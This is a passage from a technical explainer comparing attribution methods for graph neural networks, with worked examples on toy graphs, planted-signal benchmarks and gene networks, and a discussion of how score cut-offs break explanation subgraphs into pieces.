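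Grad-CAM can also score an earlier layer, whose nodes have taken in less information from other nodes. The first layer of the path has the values 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0, so Grad-CAM gives nodes 2, 3 and 4 equal scores. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues) uses the same name for a slightly different formula, which multiplies each node's features by that node's own gradient instead of the average gradient. At the first layer, this version gives nodes 2 and 4 a score of 0.078 and node 3 a score of 0.067. A paper that reports "Grad-CAM" scores therefore needs to state both the formula and the layer.

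### Methods that trace the output back to the input

The gradient ignores how much signal a node has. An obvious remedy is to multiply the two:

$$M_c(n) = \sum_k x_{n,k}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{n,k}}$$

On the path this gives 0, 0, 0.222, 0, 0. The scores refer to input nodes and add up to the output. Only node 3 is highlighted, and isolated highlights are correct in this network. With the two signals at nodes 2 and 4, the scores are 0, 0.228, 0, 0.228, 0, so both nodes stand out with a gap between them.

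Multiplying the gradient by the input also has weaknesses. A feature with value 0 always scores 0, even if zero is informative, as it might be for a gene that is switched off. And if every node has the same feature value, as in graphs where only the connections matter, the multiplication adds no information to the gradient map.

A further problem affects any method that uses the gradient at a single point. Suppose a network's output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the feature is 2, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the feature produced the whole output. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs, from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

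$$M_c(n) = \sum_k (x_{n,k} - x'_{n,k})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{n,k}}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the flat example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full output. The scores again refer to input nodes.

The baseline has to be an input the network treats as empty. A black image is a common choice for photographs, but a molecule has no obvious equivalent. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues follow McCloskey and colleagues in using a graph with the same connections in which every atom and bond has the type "unspecified". A network that has never seen such a graph might give it any label, so they add some of these empty graphs to the training data with random labels. Because the baseline keeps all the connections, the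 scores measure the effects of atom and bond types but not of the connections themselves.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the numbers that produced it, one layer at a time. If number $j$ in one layer has relevance $R_j$, then number $i$ in the layer below receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,w_{i'j} + \varepsilon}\;R_j$$

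where $a_i$ is the value of number $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small term that avoids division by zero. Each number thus receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. On the path, the output of 0.222 divides among the final nodes as 0.033, 0.044, 0.067, 0.044, 0.033. One layer down, the relevance is 0, 0.078, 0.067, 0.078, 0. At the input, node 3 has all of it, because every other node contributed zero.

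LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give the same map here. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, note that the three coincide for a single linear layer, and the same holds for the two linear layers in this case. They give different maps in networks with ReLUs and constant terms. According to Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, gradients become noisy in deep networks, and LRP works better because its rule is adjustable. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes one such adjustment, which replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(0, w)$ so that positive weights count for more.

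Excitation backpropagation takes this to the extreme and ignores negative weights altogether. It starts with a probability of 1 on the chosen class and passes it down by the rule

$$p(a_i) = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,\max(0, w_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\max(0, w_{i'j})}\;p(a_j)$$

until it reaches the input nodes. On the path, node 3 ends up with a probability of 1. A contrastive version subtracts the map for the opposite answer, which removes nodes that support both. Without that step, excitation backpropagation can't show evidence against a class, whereas LRP can. When Baldassarre and Azizpour used LRP on a network that predicts how well compounds dissolve in water, oxygen–hydrogen groups had positive scores and carbon rings negative ones, as a chemist would expect.

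The way nodes combine their neighbours' messages can also create isolated highlights. If each node keeps only the largest message instead of the average, LRP passes all the relevance to the neighbour that sent it. In the infection example, a person with several sick neighbours may appear to have caught the disease from just one, although any of the others would have been enough. Baldassarre and Azizpour warn that this makes explanations incomplete, and that the usual remedy can spread relevance to unimportant nodes instead.

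An isolated highlight at the input also doesn't mean that the network used the node by itself. Schnake and colleagues argue that an input node's score doesn't show whether the node matters on its own or because of its connections. Their method, GNN-LRP, instead scores walks, the routes a signal takes through the layers. On the path, nine walks carry the signal from node 3 to the last layer. The walks that end at nodes 1 and 5 contribute 0.033 each and the other seven contribute 0.022 each, which again adds up to 0.222. The node map marks only node 3, but the walks show how its signal moved through all five nodes. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers, but He and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the most relevant walk exactly.

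### GNNExplainer's learned mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, designed an explainer specifically for graphs. They object that gradients suit images better than adjacency matrices, whose entries are either 0 or 1, because a large gradient may hold only over a tiny interval between the two. GNNExplainer learns which edges the network needs for its prediction. It attaches an adjustable number to each edge and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, which gives a mask $\Omega$. It then multiplies the adjacency matrix by the mask, runs the trained network on the result, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed. In the form that He and colleagues give, it minimises

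$$-\log P\bigl(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \Omega,\, X\bigr) + \alpha\,\lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta\,H(\Omega)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original prediction, $X$ holds the node features and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term keeps the prediction likely. The second is the sum of the mask values and penalises large explanations. The third pushes each value towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the edges with low values. GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over features, but all nodes share it, so it doesn't help to locate a signal.

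The mask applies to edges of the input graph, so if the highlighted nodes are the ends of the edges that survive, each has at least one highlighted neighbour and none can be isolated. On the path, the four edges can be kept or dropped in 16 ways. If the network recomputes its averages each time, the output is highest (0.256) when only the two edges at node 3 remain. The explanation is then nodes 2, 3 and 4, a connected group around a single signal. Dropping the outer edges raises the output because nodes 2 and 4 then average over two numbers instead of three. If a program masked the messages without recomputing the averages, each dropped edge would lower the output, so without a size penalty the program would keep all four.

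The highlighted nodes need not form one connected group on larger graphs. Ying and colleagues expect a connected explanation when the network classifies a node, because an edge that cannot pass messages to that node has no effect on the prediction. They point out that this does not hold when the network classifies a whole graph.

Many users want scores for nodes, so the way edge scores are converted to node scores also matters. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues divide each edge's score equally between its two ends, so a neighbour gets half the score even if it had no signal. Llorente and colleagues instead use a version of GNNExplainer that learns a mask over nodes and can highlight an isolated node.

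GNNExplainer is also closer to the gradient than its design suggests. He et al. compared its masks with a simple rule that marks an edge whenever increasing its weight would support the prediction. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for masks that are identical up to scale, was 0.998 for a one-layer network and 0.847 for a four-layer one. GNNExplainer therefore largely ignores how strongly an edge matters. It also cannot distinguish edges that count against a prediction from irrelevant ones, since it removes both. The supporting proof assumes that an edge's gradient keeps the same sign whatever its mask value. That was true of most edges in node classification but very few in graph classification, so the proof applies less well to predictions such as toxicity.

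The scores for the path with its single signal are as follows.

| Method | What the scores refer to | Nodes 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input nodes | 0.161, 0.228, 0.222, 0.228, 0.161 |
| CAM | Last-layer nodes | 0.167, 0.222, 0.333, 0.222, 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | Last-layer nodes | 0.033, 0.044, 0.067, 0.044, 0.033 |
| Gradient times input | Input nodes | 0, 0, 0.222, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Input nodes | 0, 0, 0.222, 0, 0 |
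| LRP | Input nodes | 0, 0, 0.222, 0, 0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | Input nodes | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| GNNExplainer, no size penalty | Edges of the input graph | Keeps edges 2–3 and 3–4 |

The same model thus gives a smooth map, a misleading map or an isolated node, depending on the method. The chemist would do well to check which method produced the scores before asking why three atoms are scattered. However, the path is an easy case for methods that trace the output back to the input, because the signal is in one place and the network is linear. In tests with planted signals, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that CAM and integrated gradients were the most accurate overall, so spreading a signal over its neighbours doesn't always put a method at a disadvantage.

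### An early comparison on scenes and molecules

Pope and colleagues were among the first to adapt several image explainers to graphs and compare them, although Arslan and colleagues had used CAM on graphs a year earlier. Pope's group tested the gradient, CAM, Grad-CAM, and excitation backpropagation with and without the contrastive step. Their networks had three graph convolution layers followed by an average over nodes, so CAM and last-layer Grad-CAM gave the same results.

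The experiments used scene graphs and molecules. The scene graphs came from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. One task was to separate country scenes from urban ones (about 7,100 graphs), and another was to separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones (about 16,300). The molecules came in three sets, labelled respectively by whether they enter the brain from the blood, block the enzyme β-secretase, or activate the oestrogen receptor. The third set came from the toxicity collection TOX21.

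The researchers scored each explainer on three measures. Fidelity is the drop in accuracy after hiding every node with an importance above 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two compare the highlighted nodes $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the two classes:

$$\text{contrastivity} = \frac{d_H(m_0, m_1)}{|m_0 \vee m_1|}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|m_0 \vee m_1|}{|V|}$$

Here $d_H$ counts the nodes highlighted for one class but not the other, $m_0 \vee m_1$ contains the nodes highlighted for either class, and $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph. Contrastivity is therefore high when different nodes are highlighted for the two classes, and sparsity is high when few nodes are highlighted for either class. The averages for country against urban scenes were as follows, with contrastivity and sparsity in per cent.

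| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 | 0.02 | 11.67 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 99.99 | 2.82 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over layers | 0.26 | 58.41 | 0.57 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 | 29.68 | 60.92 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.07 | 81.46 | 59.35 |

The gradient had the highest fidelity, but it highlighted about 88% of the objects, and hiding that many would hurt accuracy almost regardless of which ones they were. It also highlighted practically the same objects for "country" as for "urban", probably because each object had 2,048 features and the formula gives a node a score above zero if even one of them has a positive gradient, which is likely for both classes. On the oestrogen task, the gradient's fidelity was 0.53, but its sparsity was only 0.21%, so it highlighted nearly every atom and would not help a chemist see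 which ones mattered.

Grad-CAM highlighted 97% of the objects for one class or the other, with almost no overlap, effectively dividing each scene into a country part and an urban part. Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and suggest contrastive excitation backpropagation for large ones, where a reader can't inspect every node. They rule out the gradient for explaining a particular class because its contrastivity is low.

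That last argument depends on whether explanations for different classes should differ. Llorente and colleagues doubt that they should, since two classes can share a pattern. The brain scans may be an example, because Arslan and colleagues found that their network focused on the same regions for women and men, with higher scores for women. Low contrastivity may then accurately reflect the network.

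Sparsity is the measure closest to the chemist's problem, but it only counts highlighted nodes and doesn't measure whether they are connected. If an explainer highlights three of aspirin's 13 non-hydrogen atoms, the sparsity is 77%, whether those atoms form the carboxyl group or have no bonds between them. Pope and colleagues split their maps into connected pieces, but they used them to look for recurring substructures, not to compare the explainers.

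## Checking which methods find a single important node and which find a connected group

On the five-node path, only node 3 had a signal, so it was easy to see which explainers had found it. A planted-signal test applies the same idea to trained networks. Researchers create graphs whose labels depend on nodes they have chosen, train a GNN on them, and run explainers on graphs the network hasn't seen. They measure how much of the importance falls on the chosen nodes. If an explainer highlights scattered nodes even when the label depends on a connected group, the chemist shouldn't conclude much from three scattered atoms it highlights in a molecule.

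### Four planted signals

The needle data mentioned at the start come from *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, a May 2026 preprint by Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues. They tested four kinds of signal that imitate the ways genes act together. Each node has one feature, which stands for a gene's activity. This feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, except at the signal nodes, where the researchers shifted it up for one class and down for the other.

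A needle graph has eight nodes, one of which carries the whole signal. A hub graph has ten nodes, and the signal is in one central node (shifted by 0.8) and all its neighbours (shifted by 2.0). A pathway graph has 12 nodes, five of which form a connected group and shift together. A cascade graph also has the signal in five of 12 nodes, but the signal grows from one node to the next.

The researchers made 300 graphs of each kind and trained a three-layer GNN, which classified every test graph correctly. They then explained 20 test graphs of each kind with the plain gradient (which they call saliency), integrated gradients, LRP and a version of GNNExplainer that scores nodes. The first column of figures below gives the share of needle graphs in which the top-ranked node was the needle. The other columns give the average share of importance on the true nodes, ignoring signs.

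| Method | Needle ranked first | Needle | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Chance | 0.13 | 0.13 | varies | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The bottom row, which is not in the paper, shows the result an explainer would get by ranking nodes at random or scoring them all equally. For the hub, this baseline depends on how many neighbours the hub has. On pathways and cascades, the gradient and GNNExplainer barely beat chance, while integrated gradients and LRP put about three quarters of the importance on the correct nodes.

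Higgins and colleagues conclude that the gradient is best at finding a single important node, but this depends on the measure. The gradient always ranked the needle first, yet gave it only 27% of the importance, leaving about 10% for each of the other seven nodes. Integrated gradients ranked it first in only 14 of the 20 graphs but gave it 65% on average, leaving 5% for each of the others. The gradient would therefore serve a chemist better for marking only the top atom, but integrated gradients would show the needle more clearly if every atom were shaded by its score.

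The way the paper counts hits may also put integrated gradients and LRP at a disadvantage. Both can give negative scores, which the other two methods never did in this test. The paper appears to rank nodes by signed score rather than absolute value, so a needle with a large negative score would count as a miss.

A second experiment in the same paper compared four versions of the LRP rule and got much weaker results for the needle. The network classified only about 80% of the needle graphs correctly. The version in the table ranked the needle first in 27% of graphs, compared with 70% in the first experiment, and gave it 16% of the importance, compared with 65%. The other three versions did little better. Since the rule was the same, the difference must come from the network or the data. A network that misclassifies a fifth of the graphs may well rely on the wrong nodes, and a faithful map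 would then highlight those nodes.

The networks were accurate on the other three signals. On these, the standard rule and the rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions ranked a signal node first in every graph. The share fell to 60–64% of graphs with a rule that uses only positive weights, as excitation backpropagation does, and with a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

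Integrated gradients and LRP may also have done so well on the hub simply because both give more importance to nodes with large features, and the signal nodes have the largest features in the graph. If the hub has five neighbours, scoring each node by the size of its feature, without using the network, would give the six signal nodes about 10.8 in total and the four others about 0.24 each. That puts 92% of the importance on the signal nodes, compared with 93% for integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem with image explainers that multiply the gradient by the image. Running the explainers on an untrained network would show how much of their success depends on what the network has learned.

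### A network trained on breast-cancer data

Higgins and colleagues then tried the explainers on 1,222 tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. Of these, 1,109 were from breast tumours and 113 from nearby normal tissue. Each sample is a graph whose nodes are proteins, and each node's feature is the activity of the matching gene. The edges are the 100,000 best-supported links in STRING, a database of protein interactions. The GNN learned to tell tumours from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 89.7%.

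This network has no planted signal, so the researchers looked at four genes with a known role in breast cancer: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. They compared the importance of each gene and its direct neighbours with that of all other genes. Enrichment is the average importance inside this neighbourhood divided by the average outside it. AUC is the probability that a random gene inside the neighbourhood scores higher than a random gene outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range spans the results for the four genes.

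| Method | Enrichment | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Gradient | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| LRP | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

Integrated gradients had the highest enrichment but an AUC well below chance. This can happen when a few of MYC's neighbours have very high scores. For example, if one of ten neighbours scores 100 and the other nine score 0, while every gene outside the neighbourhood scores 1, the enrichment is 10 but the AUC is only 0.1. Of the 50 genes that integrated gradients scored highest, 24 were in MYC's neighbourhood, compared with about five expected by chance. A picture of the top 50 would therefore show a prominent cluster around MYC, even though a random neighbour of MYC usually ranked below a random gene from elsewhere.

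The researchers also averaged the importance at each distance from the four genes. With integrated gradients, the average for BRCA1 was 0 at the gene itself, 0.047 at its neighbours, 0.022 two edges away, 0.0014 at three and 0.0001 at four. The other three genes had the same pattern, which they call the "eye of the storm". This pattern suggests that the relevant signal lies around these genes rather than in them. With GNNExplainer, the average for BRCA1 instead rose with distance, from 0.005 at the neighbours to 0.066 four edges away.

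The zero scores in the middle are suspicious. Integrated gradients gave 0 to all four genes, and LRP and GNNExplainer also gave 0 to BRCA1, but the gradient scored ESR1 and TP53 highly. We would expect this pattern if the activity values of these genes were missing from the input and a program had filled them in as zeros. The zero scores would then reflect missing data. Integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero) and LRP always give a zero feature a score of 0, and masking it doesn't change the model's output, so GNNExplainer gets no signal from it. The gradient can still be large because it measures how the output would change if the feature's value changed.

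The decline with distance may also occur because genes close to a hub tend to have more links than genes far from it, and message passing tends to give well-connected nodes more influence on the output. The paper calls for comparisons with genes that have similar numbers of links.

Higgins and colleagues used the pattern to search for other important genes. They converted the scores of each explainer to ranks and averaged them, with weights of 1 for integrated gradients, 1 for the gradient and 0.5 for LRP. They then gave each gene the score

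$$\text{HubScore} = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2\,m_{\geq 3}}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average importance of genes one and two edges away and $m_{\geq 3}$ is the average for all genes further out. Among about 11,000 genes, TP53 rose from 79th place with integrated gradients alone to 5th with the combined score, and BRCA1 rose from 900th to 149th. But ESR1 fell from 20th to 70th and MYC from 27th to 151st. A search for better weights settled on 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.31 for the gradient and nothing for the other two. This moved BRCA1 up to 72nd and MYC to 54th.

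These improvements are weak evidence because the researchers designed the score after looking at the same four genes, and apparently also used their ranks to choose the weights. They say that combining the explainers makes the score depend less on the number of links, which explains 2.3% of the score's variance, compared with 19.6% for integrated gradients. But the score with the tuned weights has a higher rank correlation with the number of links (0.79) than integrated gradients does (0.72).

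### Why agreement with known genes shows only plausibility

Even if an explainer highlighted all four cancer genes, its map would only be plausible, because the researchers chose these genes for their known role in the disease, not for their role in the network's predictions. The network only had to separate tumours from normal tissue. Many genes differ between the two, so it might have done this without using any of these four.

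The 100 genes with the highest hub scores have different functions depending on the explainer, even though all three lists come from the same trained network. With integrated gradients, they were mostly involved in making proteins. The gradient favoured genes for signalling between nerve cells, and the combined score favoured immune signalling and growth-factor pathways such as ERBB2. Higgins and colleagues prefer the combined list because it looks most like breast cancer. But tumours grow quickly and need a lot of protein, so the network may have relied on the protein-making genes, as the paper partly concedes. The integrated gradients list would then be more faithful to the network, despite seeming less plausible.

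### The network may not use the planted pattern

A planted signal seems to avoid this problem because the researchers know which nodes determine the label. But in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object to judging explainers this way, because a network can predict the label without using the planted pattern. An explainer that faithfully shows what the network did would then get a low score.

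Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, describe several ways this can happen. Two patterns may each be enough to determine the label, and the network may have learned only one of them. Or the network may be inaccurate and rely on something else. Scores can also be too high, because some patterns are so easy to hit that even a random explanation does well. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also lists the way researchers generate synthetic data as a common pitfall in evaluating explanations. A network may also need only part of a pattern. The "house", a popular planted pattern, has five nodes arranged like a square with a roof. If a GNN can recognise a house from part of it, an explanation that marks only that part may be complete.

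The objection may apply to the needle data too. All the nodes share the same weights and have only one feature, so the network can distinguish the needle from the other nodes only by its position in the graph. This distinction may be unnecessary, because the needle's value is large and the noise elsewhere is small, so a network that added up all eight features would usually get the right answer. Such a network is equally sensitive to every node, and a faithful gradient map would give each node an eighth of the importance. The gradient map puts only 27% of the importance on the needle, and this may therefore describe the network fairly accurately.

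Planted-signal tests are still useful if the network is accurate on new graphs and could not reach high accuracy without the pattern. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, built molecules that largely meet the second condition. Each contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms attached. The nine classes combine three elements (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) with three arrangements of the two atoms around the ring. A network that used only the elements or only the arrangement could distinguish just three groups, so one that gets all nine classes right must have used both. Even so, Groß and colleagues class agreement with a known pattern as plausibility, and checking faithfulness directly requires a fidelity test.

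### What GraphXAI adds

Agarwal and colleagues built GraphXAI, a software library for testing explainers, and ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs with planted patterns while trying to avoid the problems above. In its basic data set of 13,150 nodes, the class of a node depends on how many houses are within one edge of it. Each explainer highlights the top 25% of nodes. If $S$ is the set of highlighted nodes and $T$ the set of true nodes, the explainer scores

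$$J = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they have no node in common. Where a graph has several valid explanations, the best match counts. A random explainer provides a baseline, which the comparison by Higgins and colleagues lacks.

GraphXAI also includes datasets of real molecules. In one, the label depends on whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. In another, it depends on whether the molecule contains both fluorine and a carbonyl group, which don't have to be next to each other.

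| Method | Houses | Benzene ring | Fluorine and carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Integrated gradients, which did well on pathways and cascades, does no better than random here. One likely reason is that the class in the house data depends on how the nodes are connected, although some features also correlate with it. In the gene data, the signal was in the node features, which integrated gradients measures directly. Results from Groß and colleagues fit this explanation. They used the same overlap score but highlighted exactly as many nodes as the true pattern has. Integrated gradients scored 0.83 on their halogen molecules, against 0.36 for GNNExplainer. On random graphs with a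 house or a ring attached, it scored 0.54 and GNNExplainer 0.57.

SubgraphX searches for important subgraphs and considers only connected ones. It had the highest score on houses and benzene rings, which are connected patterns, but did far worse than random on fluorine and carbonyl. The restriction to connected subgraphs may be part of the reason, since a small one can't include two groups at opposite ends of a molecule without the atoms between them. It can't be the only reason, because Grad-CAM has no such restriction and did just as badly.

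The size of the planted pattern also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that explanations were considerably less faithful, by a fidelity measure, when the pattern was a house than when it was a triangle. According to *GraphFramEx*, another framework for evaluating explainers, tests on a few simple synthetic data sets support only narrow conclusions, so a ranking of explainers from graphs of 8 to 12 nodes may not hold for a protein network.

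### Choosing an explainer and reading a scattered map

An explainer can only show the kinds of pattern that its method allows, so the meaning of a scattered map depends on which method produced it. SubgraphX returns only connected fragments, so its output is no evidence that the network relied on a connected group. It is a reasonable choice when there are independent grounds to expect a connected group, such as a known functional group, but a poor choice for finding out whether the evidence is in one place.

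Integrated gradients and LRP can show either a group or separate nodes, and suit signals in the node features. If their highlights are scattered, it helps to check whether the highlighted nodes are just those with the largest features. The gradient can help find one decisive node, but the needle results suggest trusting its first choice more than its second or third. A chemist who always marks the top three atoms would get at least two wrong whenever only one atom matters, and those two could easily be isolated.

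The chemist can also test the explainer on molecules like the toxic one. Following McCloskey and colleagues, the chemist would label real molecules by invented rules, train the same kind of network on each rule, and explain its predictions. One rule could depend on a single functional group and another on atoms in separate places. If the explainer marks scattered atoms under both rules, the chemist can't use the three stray atoms to judge whether the evidence for toxicity is in one place. If it marks a connected group under the first rule and separate atoms under the second, the stray atoms are worth investigating.

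## Turning scores into a subgraph, and whether to require that it be connected

The chemist's three marked atoms may be scattered even if the explainer scored every atom accurately, because the usual ways of choosing which atoms to mark ignore the bonds between them.

### How a cut-off breaks a map into pieces

Both a threshold and top-k selection, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring nodes, can split a map. Take a chain of seven nodes, each joined to the next, with these scores:

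| a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 and top-k selection with $k = 3$ both keep a, e and f. The explanation subgraph then has two pieces, the isolated node {a} and the pair {e, f}.

How connected the subgraph is depends on $k$. With $k = 2$, only a and e remain, and both are isolated. With $k = 4$, b joins a, so there are two pairs and no isolated nodes. With $k = 6$, c and g tie for the last place. The six nodes form one connected piece if the software happens to pick c, and two if it picks g.

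Someone who wants a connected explanation of this chain has several options, none of them free.

| Rule | Nodes kept | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Top three, connected or not | {a}, {e, f} | 2.55 |
| Best connected set of three | {d, e, f} | 1.80 |
| Largest piece of the top three | {e, f} | 1.65 |
| Smallest connected set with all of the top three | {a, b, c, d, e, f} | 3.00 |

The best connected set of three leaves out a, the highest-scoring node in the chain, and includes d, which scores 0.15, in its place. Connecting all three top nodes takes six nodes, three of which (b, c and d) are there only to link the others. Together they add only 0.45 to the total score, but a reader who sees six marked nodes can't tell that.

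When GNNExplainer explains a prediction about a whole molecule and the explanation should be a functional group, Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece. On the chain, this rule also removes the highest-scoring node, because it has no highlighted neighbour.

Choosing $k$ is a problem in itself. Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the size of the pattern in their tests with planted patterns. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) did the same when they drew explanations from PGExplainer, which they introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. For real molecules, both teams used 10 edges. But a chemist with a new molecule doesn't know how large the pattern is, or whether there is one. Top-$k$ selection marks $k$ nodes even if all the scores are nearly equal.

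Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, call the choice of threshold a fundamental problem that researchers often neglect. On two of their datasets, they sort the scores from high to low and cut at the first drop of at least 40%. On the chain, this rule cuts between 0.8 and 0.2 and keeps the same three nodes as before. It adapts to each graph and needs no knowledge of the true pattern, although someone still has to choose the 40%. It also doesn't use the edges, so it can break a map into pieces as easily as a fixed threshold can.

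### Stray nodes around a basketball player

Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, faced this problem with a graph of 400 NBA basketball players linked by their interactions on Twitter. They trained a two-layer GNN to predict whether a player earns more than the median salary, explained its predictions with GNNExplainer, and had a language model turn each explanation into a short story. They limited each picture to seven nodes because of a psychological theory that people can take in about seven pieces of information at once.

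This cut sometimes left nodes disconnected from the rest. For player 379, whom the GNN classified as low-salary, nodes 7 and 263 had no link to the player whose salary they were supposed to explain. Cedro and Martens needed at least 14 nodes to get a connected subgraph, which they found harder to read.

This is compatible with the argument of Ying and colleagues that GNNExplainer's explanations tend to be small and connected when the network classifies a node, because their argument applies to the mask before the cut, in which even a weak edge lets some of the message through. An edge two steps from the player can have a high value while the edge that links it to the player has a middling one. If the cut to seven nodes removes the middling edge, the strong edge is no longer connected to the player.

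So the stray nodes in this picture are probably a side effect of the cut. They also make the picture invalid by GNNExplainer's standard. Ying and colleagues require that messages can reach the target node through the explanation, and messages from a disconnected piece can't reach player 379.

Fourteen nodes were probably more than necessary to connect the subgraph. The network has two layers, so it can't have used any node more than two edges from the player. One connecting node for each stray node should therefore have been enough, for a total of nine. The count reached 14 because nodes were added to the larger subgraph in order of importance, and the connecting nodes ranked low.

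Cedro and Martens conclude that readers need the written story to make sense of a fragmented picture, and nearly all of the 20 specialists they surveyed considered such stories a useful addition. But the stories for the same prediction changed with the cutoff for how many nodes to keep. In the story for seven nodes, player 379 attempted fewer field goals than his peers, while in the one for 14 nodes he attempted a particularly high number of two-point shots. A fluent story can therefore hide the explanation's dependence on the cutoff rather than fix it.

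### The case for requiring connection

The simplest argument for requiring a connected subgraph is that "disconnected nodes are hard to understand", as Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) write in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. They consider only connected subgraphs for this reason, and add that small connected patterns are the building blocks of many real networks and often determine what those networks do. They also argue that a subgraph's importance isn't the sum of its nodes' importance, since nodes interact, so their explainer, SubgraphX, scores whole subgraphs.

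SubgraphX starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece. Once the subgraph is small enough, it starts again from the full graph with another sequence of removals. In the experiments, it did this 20 times. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so SubgraphX chooses removals using Monte Carlo tree search, which at first favours removals it has rarely tried and later favours those that have led to high-scoring subgraphs.

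The score is an estimate of the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph $G_i$ as one player and each nearby node as another. It draws a random set $S_t$ of these nearby nodes and compares the network's prediction with and without the subgraph:

$$\text{Score}(G_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[f(S_t \cup G_i) - f(S_t)\bigr]$$

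Here $f$ is the predicted probability when the features of all nodes outside the brackets are set to zero, and $T$ is the number of draws (100 in the experiments).

Averaging over many sets helps with compounds like the one with three toxic groups, where masking a single group barely changed the prediction. Each group makes a difference in the draws that leave out the other two. In an idealised case where the groups are the only players and the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of one third.

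Yuan and colleagues compared SubgraphX with two explainers that don't require the highlighted subgraph to be connected, using 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. Fidelity here is the drop in the prediction after removing the highlighted part.

| Method | Fidelity | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.55 | 77.8 s |
| GNNExplainer | 0.19 | 16.2 s |
| PGExplainer | 0.18 | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training |

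SubgraphX has about three times the fidelity of the others, but requiring connected subgraphs may not be the reason. SubgraphX also searches and scores differently. Its score averages the drop in the prediction when the subgraph is removed, so it selects subgraphs by nearly the same measure that the test uses.

The search can also lose important nodes. If it removes b from the chain, the chain splits into {a} and {c, d, e, f, g}, and the search drops a because it is in the smaller piece. Yuan and colleagues tried removing nodes with many neighbours first, which should split graphs more often. This was five times faster than removing nodes with few neighbours first, but fidelity fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

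PGExplainer can encourage connection without insisting on it. It trains a small neural network to estimate, from the final features of an edge's two end nodes, how likely the edge is to belong in the explanation. The estimates treat edges as independent of one another, so by default nothing favours neighbouring edges. Luo and colleagues offer an optional penalty because in many applications the decisive pattern should be connected. For two edges that meet at node $i$, with weights $e_{ij}$ and $e_{ik}$ between 0 and 1, the penalty is

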